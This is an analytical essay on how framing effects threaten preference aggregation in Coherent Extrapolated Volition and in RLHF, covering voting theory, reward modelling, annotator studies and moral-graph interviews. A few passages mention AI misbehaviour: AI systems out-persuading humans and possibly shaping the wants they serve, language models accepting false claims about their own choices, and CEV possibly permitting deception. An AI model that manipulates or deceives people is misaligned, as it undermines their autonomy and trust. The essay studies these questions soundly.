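CEV would extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, so an AI that could not tell what one patient wanted might still learn what people want on the whole. Yudkowsky thought some wishes of a whole population might be much easier to predict than those of one person. In his example, the AI is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something. He suggested that this might be enough to design CEV's successor. Premise 5 of the objection is that combining many people's answers does not cancel the effect of the frame.

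### What a larger sample removes

Suppose people rate their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. A simple model divides each answer into three parts:

*answer* = *s* + *f* + *e*

Here *s* is the person's stable opinion, *f* is the shift that the frame causes, and *e* is random noise, such as a slip or a passing mood. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points and is independent from person to person. Averaging *n* answers reduces that standard deviation to 20/√*n*, which is 2 points for 100 people and 0.02 points for a million. Averaging does not reduce the shift, because everyone heard the same wording. If the average stable opinion is 48, a large survey will give an average very close to 54 when the wording adds 6 points, and very close to 42 when it subtracts 6.

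A wording can shift the average answer even if it doesn't affect everyone in the same way. If it adds 12 points to half of the answers and nothing to the rest, the average rises by 6. The shifts cancel only if the wording raises some answers and lowers others by the same total amount.

Mixing the two wordings equally would bring the average back to 48, but the designer could not know that 48 was the right answer. He would see only the averages of 54 and 42, which would be the same if the stable opinion were 44 and one wording added 10 while the other subtracted 2. Surveying more people would not help him decide between these explanations, and some people may have no stable opinion.

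Formal models of framing have a similar structure. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model, which adds the effects of the background and of the options on offer to an option's context-free value. In *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), each option has an underlying value and gets a boost if the frame emphasises it. If people are indifferent between the options or know nothing about them, the boosts alone make some options more popular than others. In this model, emphasising every option equally leaves their relative popularity unchanged if each boost is proportional to the option's underlying value, but emphasis could also help weak options more than strong ones.

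Yudkowsky's figure of 78% to 82% allows for uncertainty about the result of one extrapolation procedure. If an equally sensible procedure presented the arguments differently and produced agreement of 58% to 62%, the AI could be 99% confident of both results.

### A hundred people and two wordings

Suppose an AI could release altered mosquitoes that would wipe out the species that spreads malaria in some region. Two descriptions of the plan contain the same facts, but one starts with the lives it would save and the other with the species it would destroy. Of 100 people, 40 support the release and 35 oppose it whichever description they read, while the other 25 support it only if they read the first. The release wins 65 to 35 if everyone reads the first description and loses 60 to 40 if everyone reads the second.

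The AI could give a share *w* of people the first description and the rest the second. If the 25 are divided in the same proportion, A gets 40 + 25*w* votes and B gets 60 − 25*w*, so A wins when *w* is above 0.4. An equal split therefore favours A by 52.5 votes to 47.5 on average.

With only 100 people, the result also depends on chance. If a coin toss decides which description each person reads, A wins about 79% of the time, B wins about 11%, and otherwise they tie. In a population of millions with the same proportions, A would win almost every time. But the designer could add a third description that also starts with the lost species and differs slightly in wording. If each description goes to a third of the people, *w* is one-third and B wins almost every time. Randomising stops anyone from steering the vote by choosing a single wording, but the designer still decides which wordings to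 include and how often to use each.

The frame can change the winner only if the people who follow it outnumber the lead among everyone else. Here 25 people follow the frame and the lead is 5. If 70 people firmly wanted A and 5 firmly wanted B, A would win under any wording. Premise 5 is therefore a serious problem for CEV on close questions, and on questions few people have thought about. Some evidence from real votes suggests that familiarity matters. Binder and colleagues found in 2015 that framing affected support for little-known ballot measures in California, but that vigorous campaigning substantially weakened the effect.

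### Arrow's theorem and voters who depend on the frame

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous result about the difficulty of combining preferences, and it is easy to confuse with premise 5. His theorem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, which Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, applies to AI systems that learn from human judgements. As *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* explains, Arrow showed that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions, which conflict once there are at least three options:

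- It works for any rankings people might have and always produces a complete ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person always gets her way.

Three people are enough to show the difficulty. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's majority preferences are circular, like the pizza diner's, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

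*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that social choice theory normally takes people's preferences as given and studies how to combine them. In the mosquito case, 25 people have no fixed ranking to submit, so the problem arises before their preferences are combined. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two options, as there are here, but the frame can still decide which option wins.

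*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) argues that some of Arrow's conditions are too strict. It considers letting the choice between two options depend on how people rank other options, or dropping the requirement that the group make all its choices from a single ranking. CEV already goes beyond rankings by counting how strongly people hold their wishes. Changes like these can help combine settled preferences, but they do not determine which ranking to record for someone whose ranking changes with the framing.

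In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) model an election in which voters see the options one at a time and approve any number of them. Each voter has a fixed ranking, but she approves an option only if she finds it acceptable and has not already seen one she likes better. Her ballot can therefore depend on the order in which she sees the options.

In one example, five voters find projects a and b acceptable. Two prefer a, and three prefer b. If all of them see their favourite first, each approves only that one, and b wins by three votes to two. If they all see project a first, the two who prefer it approve only a. The other three approve a because they have seen nothing better yet, and then also approve b, so a wins by five votes to three.

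Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that the only voting rules of this kind immune to the order of presentation are those that select the same winners regardless of the ballots. Under any other rule, there is some situation in which changing one voter's ballot changes the result. They show that this voter could have preferences that lead her to submit either ballot, depending on the order in which she sees the options, so a single voter is enough to make the result depend on that order.

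The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that order usually matters. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou also show that an organiser who knows nothing about voters' preferences cannot safely manipulate any rule that meets two modest conditions about unanimous approval. An AI with a model of every mind would have all the information it needed to manipulate the vote, but it could also read the five rankings directly, see that three people prefer b, and ignore the ballots. The reply that CEV is not a survey therefore succeeds in this model, because every voter has a settled ranking. It helps with the 25 people in the mosquito case only if they have settled rankings too.

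### How much an unsettled wish should count

Yudkowsky's rule that strong wishes can outweigh weaker ones would apply to the 25. A wish also counts for less if it is muddled and for more if the person has a settled philosophy behind it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. For the 10% to prevail in a simple weighted vote, each of their wishes would have to count more than six times as much as each wish of the 60%.

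In the mosquito case, suppose the AI multiplies the votes of the 25 by a discount *d* between 0 and 1. If everyone reads about the lives saved, A wins at any discount. If everyone reads about the lost species, B gets 35 + 25*d* votes to A's 40, so B wins when *d* is above 0.2. The result therefore still depends on the wording if the 25 count at half weight, but A wins either way if they count at less than a fifth. Yudkowsky gives no figure for the discount.

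This is a reasonable way to keep the wording from deciding the result, but it makes the result more sensitive to how the AI measures the strength of the remaining wishes. If the AI ignores the 25 but finds that B's firm supporters care 15% more than A's, B wins by 40.25 to 40.

The discount may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose the 100 people live in two regions of 50 each. In the north, 35 firmly want A and 15 firmly want B. In the south, 5 firmly want A, 20 firmly want B, and 25 follow the frame. If the AI ignores the 25, the south has half of the population but only a third of the votes, and A wins 40 to 35. If the 25 had split in the same proportions as their neighbours with firm views, B would have won 55 to 45. This estimate could be wrong because, as Goldin and Reck warn, people who are easily swayed may want different things from those who are not. But leaving the 25 out also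 affects the result, because it gives their neighbours less influence than other people.

Framing affects some groups more than others. In the study of carbon charges, the word "tax" put off many Republicans but hardly any Democrats. An AI that tested people with that word would discount Republicans' wishes about the climate more than Democrats'. The designer's choice of test wordings could therefore determine whose wishes the AI discounts.

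Yudkowsky also wanted a "no" to be easier to establish than a "yes". Steering humanity towards a narrow range of futures should take more agreement than steering it away from one, and muddle, spread and distance should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". As an example, he imagines an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake because of this, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

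The asymmetry is a sensible precaution, but applying it requires someone to decide which option is the "no". Suppose the AI needs 60% support to cause something and 40% to prevent it. If it ignores the 25, A has about 53% of the remaining votes and B has about 47%. If the AI counts the release as causing something, A falls short of 60% and B has enough support to block it. But the release would also prevent deaths from malaria, and if the AI counts it as prevention, A has more than the 40% it needs. The AI could look for a standard that doesn't depend on wording, such as how much each option would change the world compared with leaving it alone, but the designer would then be favoring the current state of affairs.

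When Yudkowsky demoted these rules to "auxiliary dynamics", extra rules for a world that people might live in, he worried especially about compromise. He argued that if people must compromise on every change, they can almost never remove the requirement to compromise. A strong enough win might therefore need the power to rewrite the first procedure completely.

This demotion leaves the designer without an agreed rule for the 25. It also makes the choice of rule more important, because people whose answers depend on the frame could supply the winning margin for a change that governs every later decision.

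A poor rule for combining wishes can be disastrous even if nobody's wishes depend on the frame. On Arbital, Yudkowsky refers to a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which different views bargain over decisions. If bargaining fails, each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of this starting point. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven with a value of 1, and the other 1% would create a hell for everyone else with a value of −100. The average value of the starting point is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 99% would have reason to give up almost everything to avoid it.

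### Acting only where people agree

Yudkowsky's main reply to worries about incoherence is that the AI should act where people's wishes cohere and leave the rest alone. On Arbital, he supposes that people agree in not wanting an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their pizza. If the extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, he would suspect a mistake in the procedure and rethink it. He adds that a project shouldn't need a dozen attempts, because the first version to pass would probably still have flaws, only hidden ones.

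He also finds it implausible that there could be no way to help a large group of people. An AI could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like. If two people want juice and it can bring only one kind, it can look for a kind they both like.

This reply greatly weakens premise 5. In the kidney experiment, for example, nearly everyone agreed on the lopsided cases. Yudkowsky guesses that people's extrapolated wishes are more likely to converge when the need is more obvious. If so, CEV could still prevent mass starvation or human extinction. It would offer less guidance on how much risk to take for a better future, or on how to divide resources between people and animals. Yudkowsky accepts that with enough spread, one could no longer speak of what humanity wanted, even for emergency aid.

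Requiring broad agreement also creates a threshold, and a change of frame can move support across it. Suppose the AI acts only with 80% support. If 75 people firmly favour a plan, 15 firmly oppose it and 10 follow the frame, one wording produces 85% support and the other produces 75%. The frame still determines whether the AI acts, although it can no longer make the AI do the opposite of the plan.

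To prevent this, the AI could count only the support that survives every wording, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does for one person. It would then find 75% support and do nothing. But many people would have no stable preference between some options, so their rankings would be incomplete. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) notes that Arrow's theorem does not apply to such incomplete rankings, although Pini and colleagues proved a similar result for a restricted class of them. One rule that escapes the theorem ranks x above y only when everyone does, but it leaves most options unranked as soon as people disagree.

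Doing nothing is itself an outcome that people may object to. In the mosquito case, neither option has 80% support under either wording, so the AI leaves the mosquitoes alone. B's supporters get what they want and people continue to die of malaria, even though more people firmly want A than firmly want B. One reader on Arbital imagined becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk about it. People would have good reason to object whether he divided all resources equally or did nothing. Yudkowsky had made a related concession in 2004, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

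A defender can answer that waiting usually leaves more options open. The AI could release the mosquitoes next year if people came to agree, but it might not be able to restore an extinct species. That is a good reason to wait when delay does little harm, as with pizza toppings. But the AI could not bring back the people who die in the meantime either, so it would need some way to compare the two losses.

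### How the description of an issue affects agreement

Even if every person's views are stable, the group's decision can depend on how someone divides the question into parts. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, illustrate this with the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. They imagine a committee of three that must choose one of the two cities for the parliament and one for the government.

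| Member | Parliament moves to Berlin | Government moves to Berlin | Both are in the same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict one another, since answering any two of the questions settles the third. If the committee votes on the first two questions, both institutions move. If it votes on just one institution and on whether to keep the two together, only that institution moves. The three pairs of questions cover the same possibilities, but each leads to the plan a different member wanted.

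Cariani and colleagues prove that, once there are enough independent yes-or-no issues, no rule that always reaches a complete decision can both treat everyone equally and give the same result however the issues are described. The number of issues needed is the base-2 logarithm of *n* + 2, rounded up, where *n* is the number of people, so 33 issues are enough for eight billion people. A rule that is unaffected by description can depend only on which people agree with each other on every issue. If every two people disagree on at least one issue, the rule has to adopt one person's entire set of views, and it can select that person only by name.

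They also show that a rule can have both properties if the group may remain undecided. For example, a rule could adopt the most common complete set of views and make no decision when several sets are tied, as they are in the committee of three. This result formally supports Yudkowsky's willingness to let the AI abstain.

However, the rule has the serious drawback of ignoring partial agreement. Two people who agree on 32 of 33 issues count as having different views, just like two people who disagree on everything. If no two people had exactly the same views, the rule would decide only the points on which everyone agreed.

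Acting on each issue separately whenever 99% of people agree would avoid that veto, but the result could again depend on how the issues are described. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 proposals, and each person opposes a different one. Each proposal has 99% support, so the AI would carry out all of them. If someone presented them as a single package, every person would oppose part of it, and the package might have no support. A new description can also produce agreement, since people who will never agree on a pizza topping might nearly all agree that each person should choose her own.

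If the designer asks people which procedure they prefer, their answers may also depend on the frame. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon studied cases like the committee's, in which most people accept each of two propositions but only a minority accept both together. He asked participants whether to hold two separate votes or one vote on the combination. In two experiments, the same people changed their preferred procedure when he described the judgements positively instead of negatively, which led to large swings in the collective decisions they endorsed.

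## The same problem in methods that align AI with human judgements

Nobody has built CEV, but companies already train chatbots on human judgements, which they use more or less as people give them. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has no step at which people learn more or think for longer, so any influence of the frame on their answers can pass straight into the AI.

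### From comparisons to a reward score

RLHF has three steps:

1. Paid annotators read a prompt with two possible responses and mark the one they think is better.
2. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every response a score.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces responses with high scores.

For the second step, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe in detail in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. If *d* is the score of response A minus the score of response B, the model assumes that an annotator prefers A with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A's score is higher by 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

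The method assumes a stable preference here, because the score depends only on the prompt and the response. If an annotator picks A today and B tomorrow, the model treats the change as random variation around a fixed difference in score.

Suppose the hundred people in the mosquito example compare two chatbot answers, one recommending the release and one opposing it. If they have all just read about the lives saved, 65 prefer the first answer, and its score is 0.62 higher than the second's. If they have read about the lost species instead, only 40 prefer the first answer, and its score is 0.41 lower. A reward model trained on either set of choices would fit its data well, but the chatbot would learn to recommend the release from the first set and to oppose it from the second.

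Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out a further problem when users judge responses to their own prompts. Doctors ask more technical questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers, so a reward model may learn to favour technical answers to technical questions, whoever asks them. The same could happen with framing, since someone who is afraid of an operation may both ask how many patients die and prefer a cautious answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn that no model can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If annotators only ever see a question in one wording, no one can tell from the data how much of their preference came from the wording.

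### Sorting annotators' answers

RLHF assumes that people have preferences about a model's responses, that the annotation task captures those preferences, and that combining many annotators' judgements recovers the truth when they disagree. Most critics have questioned the last assumption, but *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, questions the first two.

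They sort annotators' answers into four classes. Non-attitudes, which they would exclude or give less weight, carry no information about what a person values. Constructed preferences carry some information, but it may not hold in another context. Measurement artefacts come from faults in the task or from careless reading. Genuine preferences are the ones a developer should train on, although some are firmer than others.

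Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling the classes apart by asking people again later, changing the wording, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. But annotators can pass these consistency tests while interpreting the question differently. For example, one may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting.

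They first looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. They found 136 pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of these pairs had identical responses, so in the rest the annotator may have had a good reason to give different scores. In 44 cases the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

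Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 were answers that had already changed, so these figures don't mean that most of PRISM consists of non-attitudes. The classification also depended heavily on content. A changed score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because the researchers thought there was nothing in a greeting to have a preference about. But people gave these scores during longer conversations, and someone who has just had a frustrating exchange may reasonably dislike a cheerful "You're welcome".

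For wording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to an AI were. Three pairs of requests seemed to them equivalent:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm, first request | Average harm, second request | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
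| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The first two rows have similar values in the last column but different consequences for training. More than a fifth of the ratings of the app requests changed a lot, but they changed in both directions, so the averages hardly moved. For the reactor, more people changed their ratings in one direction than the other, which shifted the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove that shift.

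It is less clear that the requests are equivalent. One of the reactor requests asks how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms". The other asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like ordinary engineering until the part about suppressing automatic shutdown. The two Goldman Sachs requests are different questions, both harmless. One researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

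Their direct test of wording had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them. Yet only about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed their ratings by 15 points or more on either pair. Two people could hardly produce so large an average shift, so these results are best treated as a pilot.

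### Removing the inconsistent annotators

In the paper's most widely quoted result, removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, changing whether the request was judged harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency measure. They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt, a realistic number for RLHF, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

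The verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, compared with draws from all annotators. PluriHarms contains 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%. Together, the two counts would be close to the headline figure of 18.6%, which may combine them.

The verdicts changed partly because consistent annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than inconsistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards permissiveness and not just noise, but their measure allows another explanation. It divides how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by how much they vary across random sets of requests. An annotator who gives 100 to every request about weapons therefore counts as perfectly consistent on that theme, while one who distinguishes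 a history question from a recipe for a bomb looks less consistent. Some of the people the filter removes may have well-formed views that depend on the details of a request.

Either way, the filter favours one side of a moral disagreement, because it would disproportionately remove people who judge requests more leniently. Age, sex, politics and similar traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the people removed would not come mainly from one demographic group. Yudkowsky's rule of giving muddled wishes less weight could have the same effect in CEV. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

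### People who defended the response they rejected

In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended photographs they had not chosen. Wu (2026) adapted these experiments to RLHF in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and justified some of their choices in writing. For four of each person's choices, the page asking for a justification showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

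One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly states that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some of this is probably a failure of memory. The rejected response was no longer next to the chosen one, the texts were unfamiliar, and nobody had told participants to remember them. Some participants did remember something of their original choice, because they gave reasons that matched it even though the page showed the other response. Inattention may explain other cases, since people skimming a page under a reassuring heading have little reason to check it. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Forty per cent showed some awareness of them, including nine who described the trick afterwards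 but had never objected during the task.

The experiment is weaker evidence about preference. Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen, and in ordinary RLHF the first choice would already be in the dataset. Testing whether people had a preference would require showing them the same pair again and seeing whether they chose the same response. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which hints that many pairs were close. If so, people lost track of choices they had never cared much about. Wu also cites earlier studies in which people's later choices favored the option that had been swapped in, which suggests that defending a response could create a preference for it.

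The experiment undermines one safeguard a developer might use, which is to ask annotators to explain their choices and keep only those with a convincing explanation. The explanations people wrote for swapped responses were about as long as the others and took about as much time.

### When the labels are wrong

Wu also trained reward models on a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, a model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the smaller of the two models Wu tested still scored above 61%. With 50% reversed, it did no better than chance.

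This robustness arises because randomly reversing fewer than half the labels shrinks the better response's lead but doesn't eliminate it. If 80% of annotators prefer A and a random 30% of labels are reversed, A still wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. In Wu's experiment, the average score gap between the better and worse responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

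Framing effects tend to be largest when options are closely matched, so they differ from random reversals. Another of Wu's tests comes closer to this pattern. Reversing the 30% of labels for which the models measured the least difference between the responses almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact.

Accuracy has a more basic weakness as a check on framing, because developers usually measure it on comparisons collected in the same way as the training data. If the instructions lead annotators to favour longer answers, for example, this effect will appear in both sets, and learning it will raise a reward model's measured accuracy.

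### Ratings and rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Similarly, some AI developers ask annotators to rate each response, while others ask which of two is better. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of feedback and found that the preferences implied by ratings and rankings disagreed about 60% of the time for both human and AI annotators.

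The format also affected which chatbot seemed best. Evaluators preferred the chatbot trained on rankings when they compared responses directly, but not when they rated responses one at a time. Developers therefore cannot determine which format better captures people's preferences by asking people to evaluate the resulting chatbots, because they would have to choose a format for that evaluation too.

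More recent work has mostly examined AI judges, which now do much of this labelling. Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave weaker responses superficial features that AI judges tend to like. This changed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases where the judge scored each response separately. Separate scores look steadier in that test, but people's scores in PRISM ranged from 10 to 100 for the same greeting.

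Many datasets convert ratings into rankings, which can hide errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that nobody noticed until someone inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Borda counts and hidden frames

When annotators disagree for reasons missing from the data, the reward model still has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such reasons "hidden context" and prove that the model's scores then rank responses by *Borda count*, which depends on how often each response beats each of the others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that ranking this way can have counter-intuitive results.

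Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. When training reaches the best fit, the total number of wins the model predicts for each response across all its rivals equals the number it actually had. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so the order of the scores must match the order of total wins.

The hidden context could be a frame, and then the problem arises even if all annotators agree with one another. Take three chatbot answers to a patient with lung cancer: A recommends surgery, B recommends radiation and C recommends no treatment. After reading about survivors, every annotator ranks A over B over C. After reading about deaths, they are all so afraid of surgery that they rank B over C over A. If 60% of the comparisons follow the first description, these are the win rates:

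| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, surgery | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, radiation | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C, no treatment | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each of the other two options by 60% to 40%, but B gets the highest score, so the chatbot learns to recommend radiation. If the developer had left out C, which nobody prefers to B, the chatbot would have learned to recommend surgery.

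If a share *w* of comparisons follows the first description, A's total is 2*w* and B's is 2 − *w*, so A scores higher than B only if *w* is above two-thirds. With eight answers like C instead of one, *w* would have to be above 90%. The result thus depends on how often annotators see each description and how many versions of a poor answer the developer includes, neither of which has anything to do with what anyone wants.

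Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend recording the context and learning preferences separately for each one. To do this for frames, the developer would have to notice that the description mattered and vary it on purpose. The reward model could then learn that people favour surgery under one description and radiation under the other. This is an improvement because it makes the conflict visible, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing between the two, as Bernheim and Rangel's analyst did.

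### Interviewing people about their values

Another remedy is to ask people about the values behind their choices instead of having them pick responses. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built such a system, which they call a *moral graph*. They tested it with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics.

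Each participant chose one of three difficult situations, such as a Christian girl telling a chatbot that she is considering an abortion and asking what to do. A GPT-4 interviewer then asked what the participant thought an AI should consider in replying. If the participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about the good that the rule protects, a time when the participant had lived by it, or someone they admired. It then used the conversation to write a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

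To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another and explained what they had learned. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages, which also counts indirect support. If people think A is wiser than B, and D wiser than A, support for B also raises D's rank.

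Of the participants, 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the place of their own value in the graph was fair. "Informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered or had an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues regard the rise as a sign that the graph reflects relevant experience, but it also means that the designer's counting rule affected which value came out on top.

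They contrast the graph with CEV, which in their view treats people as black boxes and guesses what they would want. This doesn't quite match Yudkowsky's plan, in which the AI would read a person's mind in detail. Still, anyone can inspect the graph and trace a value back to the people who expressed it, which nobody could do with the fifty years of growing up imagined in CEV.

The graph extrapolates only one step at a time. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and that people could check each arrow. Mahatma Armstrong also took one step at a time, with a reason for each, and ended up destroying all life. People might approve every arrow but reject the value at the end of a long path. Klingefjord and colleagues say that their evidence that such judgements chain together covers at least one step.

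In 2025 Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others widened the project in *Full-Stack Alignment*, which argues for richer models of values in institutions as well as in AI systems.

### Does the interviewer's wording matter?

The moral graph's frame includes the interviewer's questions, the wording of the card and the story. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the instructions to steer people from slogans towards personal experience, which they see as removing political noise. Someone who sincerely believes in a rule against abortion might feel that the interviewer kept asking until the rule became something softer. However, participants whose opening answers were strongly ideological were just as likely as others to accept the final card as expressing what they cared about.

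That acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu's participants also accepted and defended texts they had not chosen. Someone who has just discussed a value for several minutes is probably less likely to accept a wrong description of it than to accept the wrong paragraph about Venus, but the interviewer wrote the card, and the person had no other version to compare it with.

The stories are a greater concern because each one gives a reason for thinking that the second value improves on the first and none for the opposite view. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories and that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people. A simple test would give half of the participants a story in which someone moves from A to B and the other half an equally good one in which someone moves from B to A. If majorities in both groups thought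 the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the story rather than the values. The near absence of cycles is reassuring only if people also saw stories in the reverse direction.

AI systems have become much better at changing people's minds since then. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Those systems were instructed to persuade, while an interviewer would be instructed only to ask questions. But an interviewer with the same abilities could influence people through its choice of follow-up questions without anyone intending it. This is a practical version of Armstrong's worry that an AI could shape the wants it is supposed to satisfy. Independent groups would need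 to run interviews with different systems and instructions, and check whether the same kinds of people ended up with the same values.

### Simulated respondents

Developers could avoid influencing real people by asking simulations of them instead, which is also closer to what CEV would do. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to have a language model answer as each person would. On a standard social survey, the simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

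Other results are less encouraging. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulations of people from their earlier answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations with the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's averaged only about 0.2. CEV requires predictions about questions people have never considered, so its task is more like these new studies than a familiar survey.

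Better simulations would not remove framing effects either, because an accurate simulation of a person would reproduce them. But researchers could ask a simulated person the same question in a hundred wordings, without her remembering the earlier ones, which would help show which of her answers are stable.

Language models also have instabilities of their own. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between responses, then calmly but falsely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the rest accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. Much of this resistance came from the models rereading what they had written. When they gave only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, although six models still detected nearly every false claim. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider,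 acceptance was usually far higher, with a median of 91% across thirteen models. All of these models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may behave differently. But a developer who replaces human annotators with a model still has to test whether its judgements depend on how the question is framed, as with people.

### Giving up on extrapolated agreement

Some researchers have stopped looking for what people would agree on under ideal conditions. In a 2025 paper that compares moral progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics. They want AI to behave appropriately, which means following the norms of its community and situation. The earlier *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* explains the theory of norms behind this approach.

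Norms have an advantage over private preferences because other people enforce them, so an AI can observe what people praise or punish. But the AI still has to learn from people which norm applies, and their answer can depend on how the situation is described. When an AI writes a eulogy for a grieving son, he could be described as getting help with a speech or as passing off a machine's feelings as his own. Under existing norms, the first is acceptable and the second is wrong, and people who have never met the situation may judge it by whichever description they hear. The developer also has to decide whose community's norms count when the son's family and the other mourners disagree.

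In their workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) would instead hold AI to fixed minimum standards. They want AI to be as competent as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, even where a local majority prefers otherwise. Developers can check these standards against something other than approval, such as whether a forecast came true. Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since it would allow an AI to deceive people, which their standards rule out, if idealised humanity wanted that.

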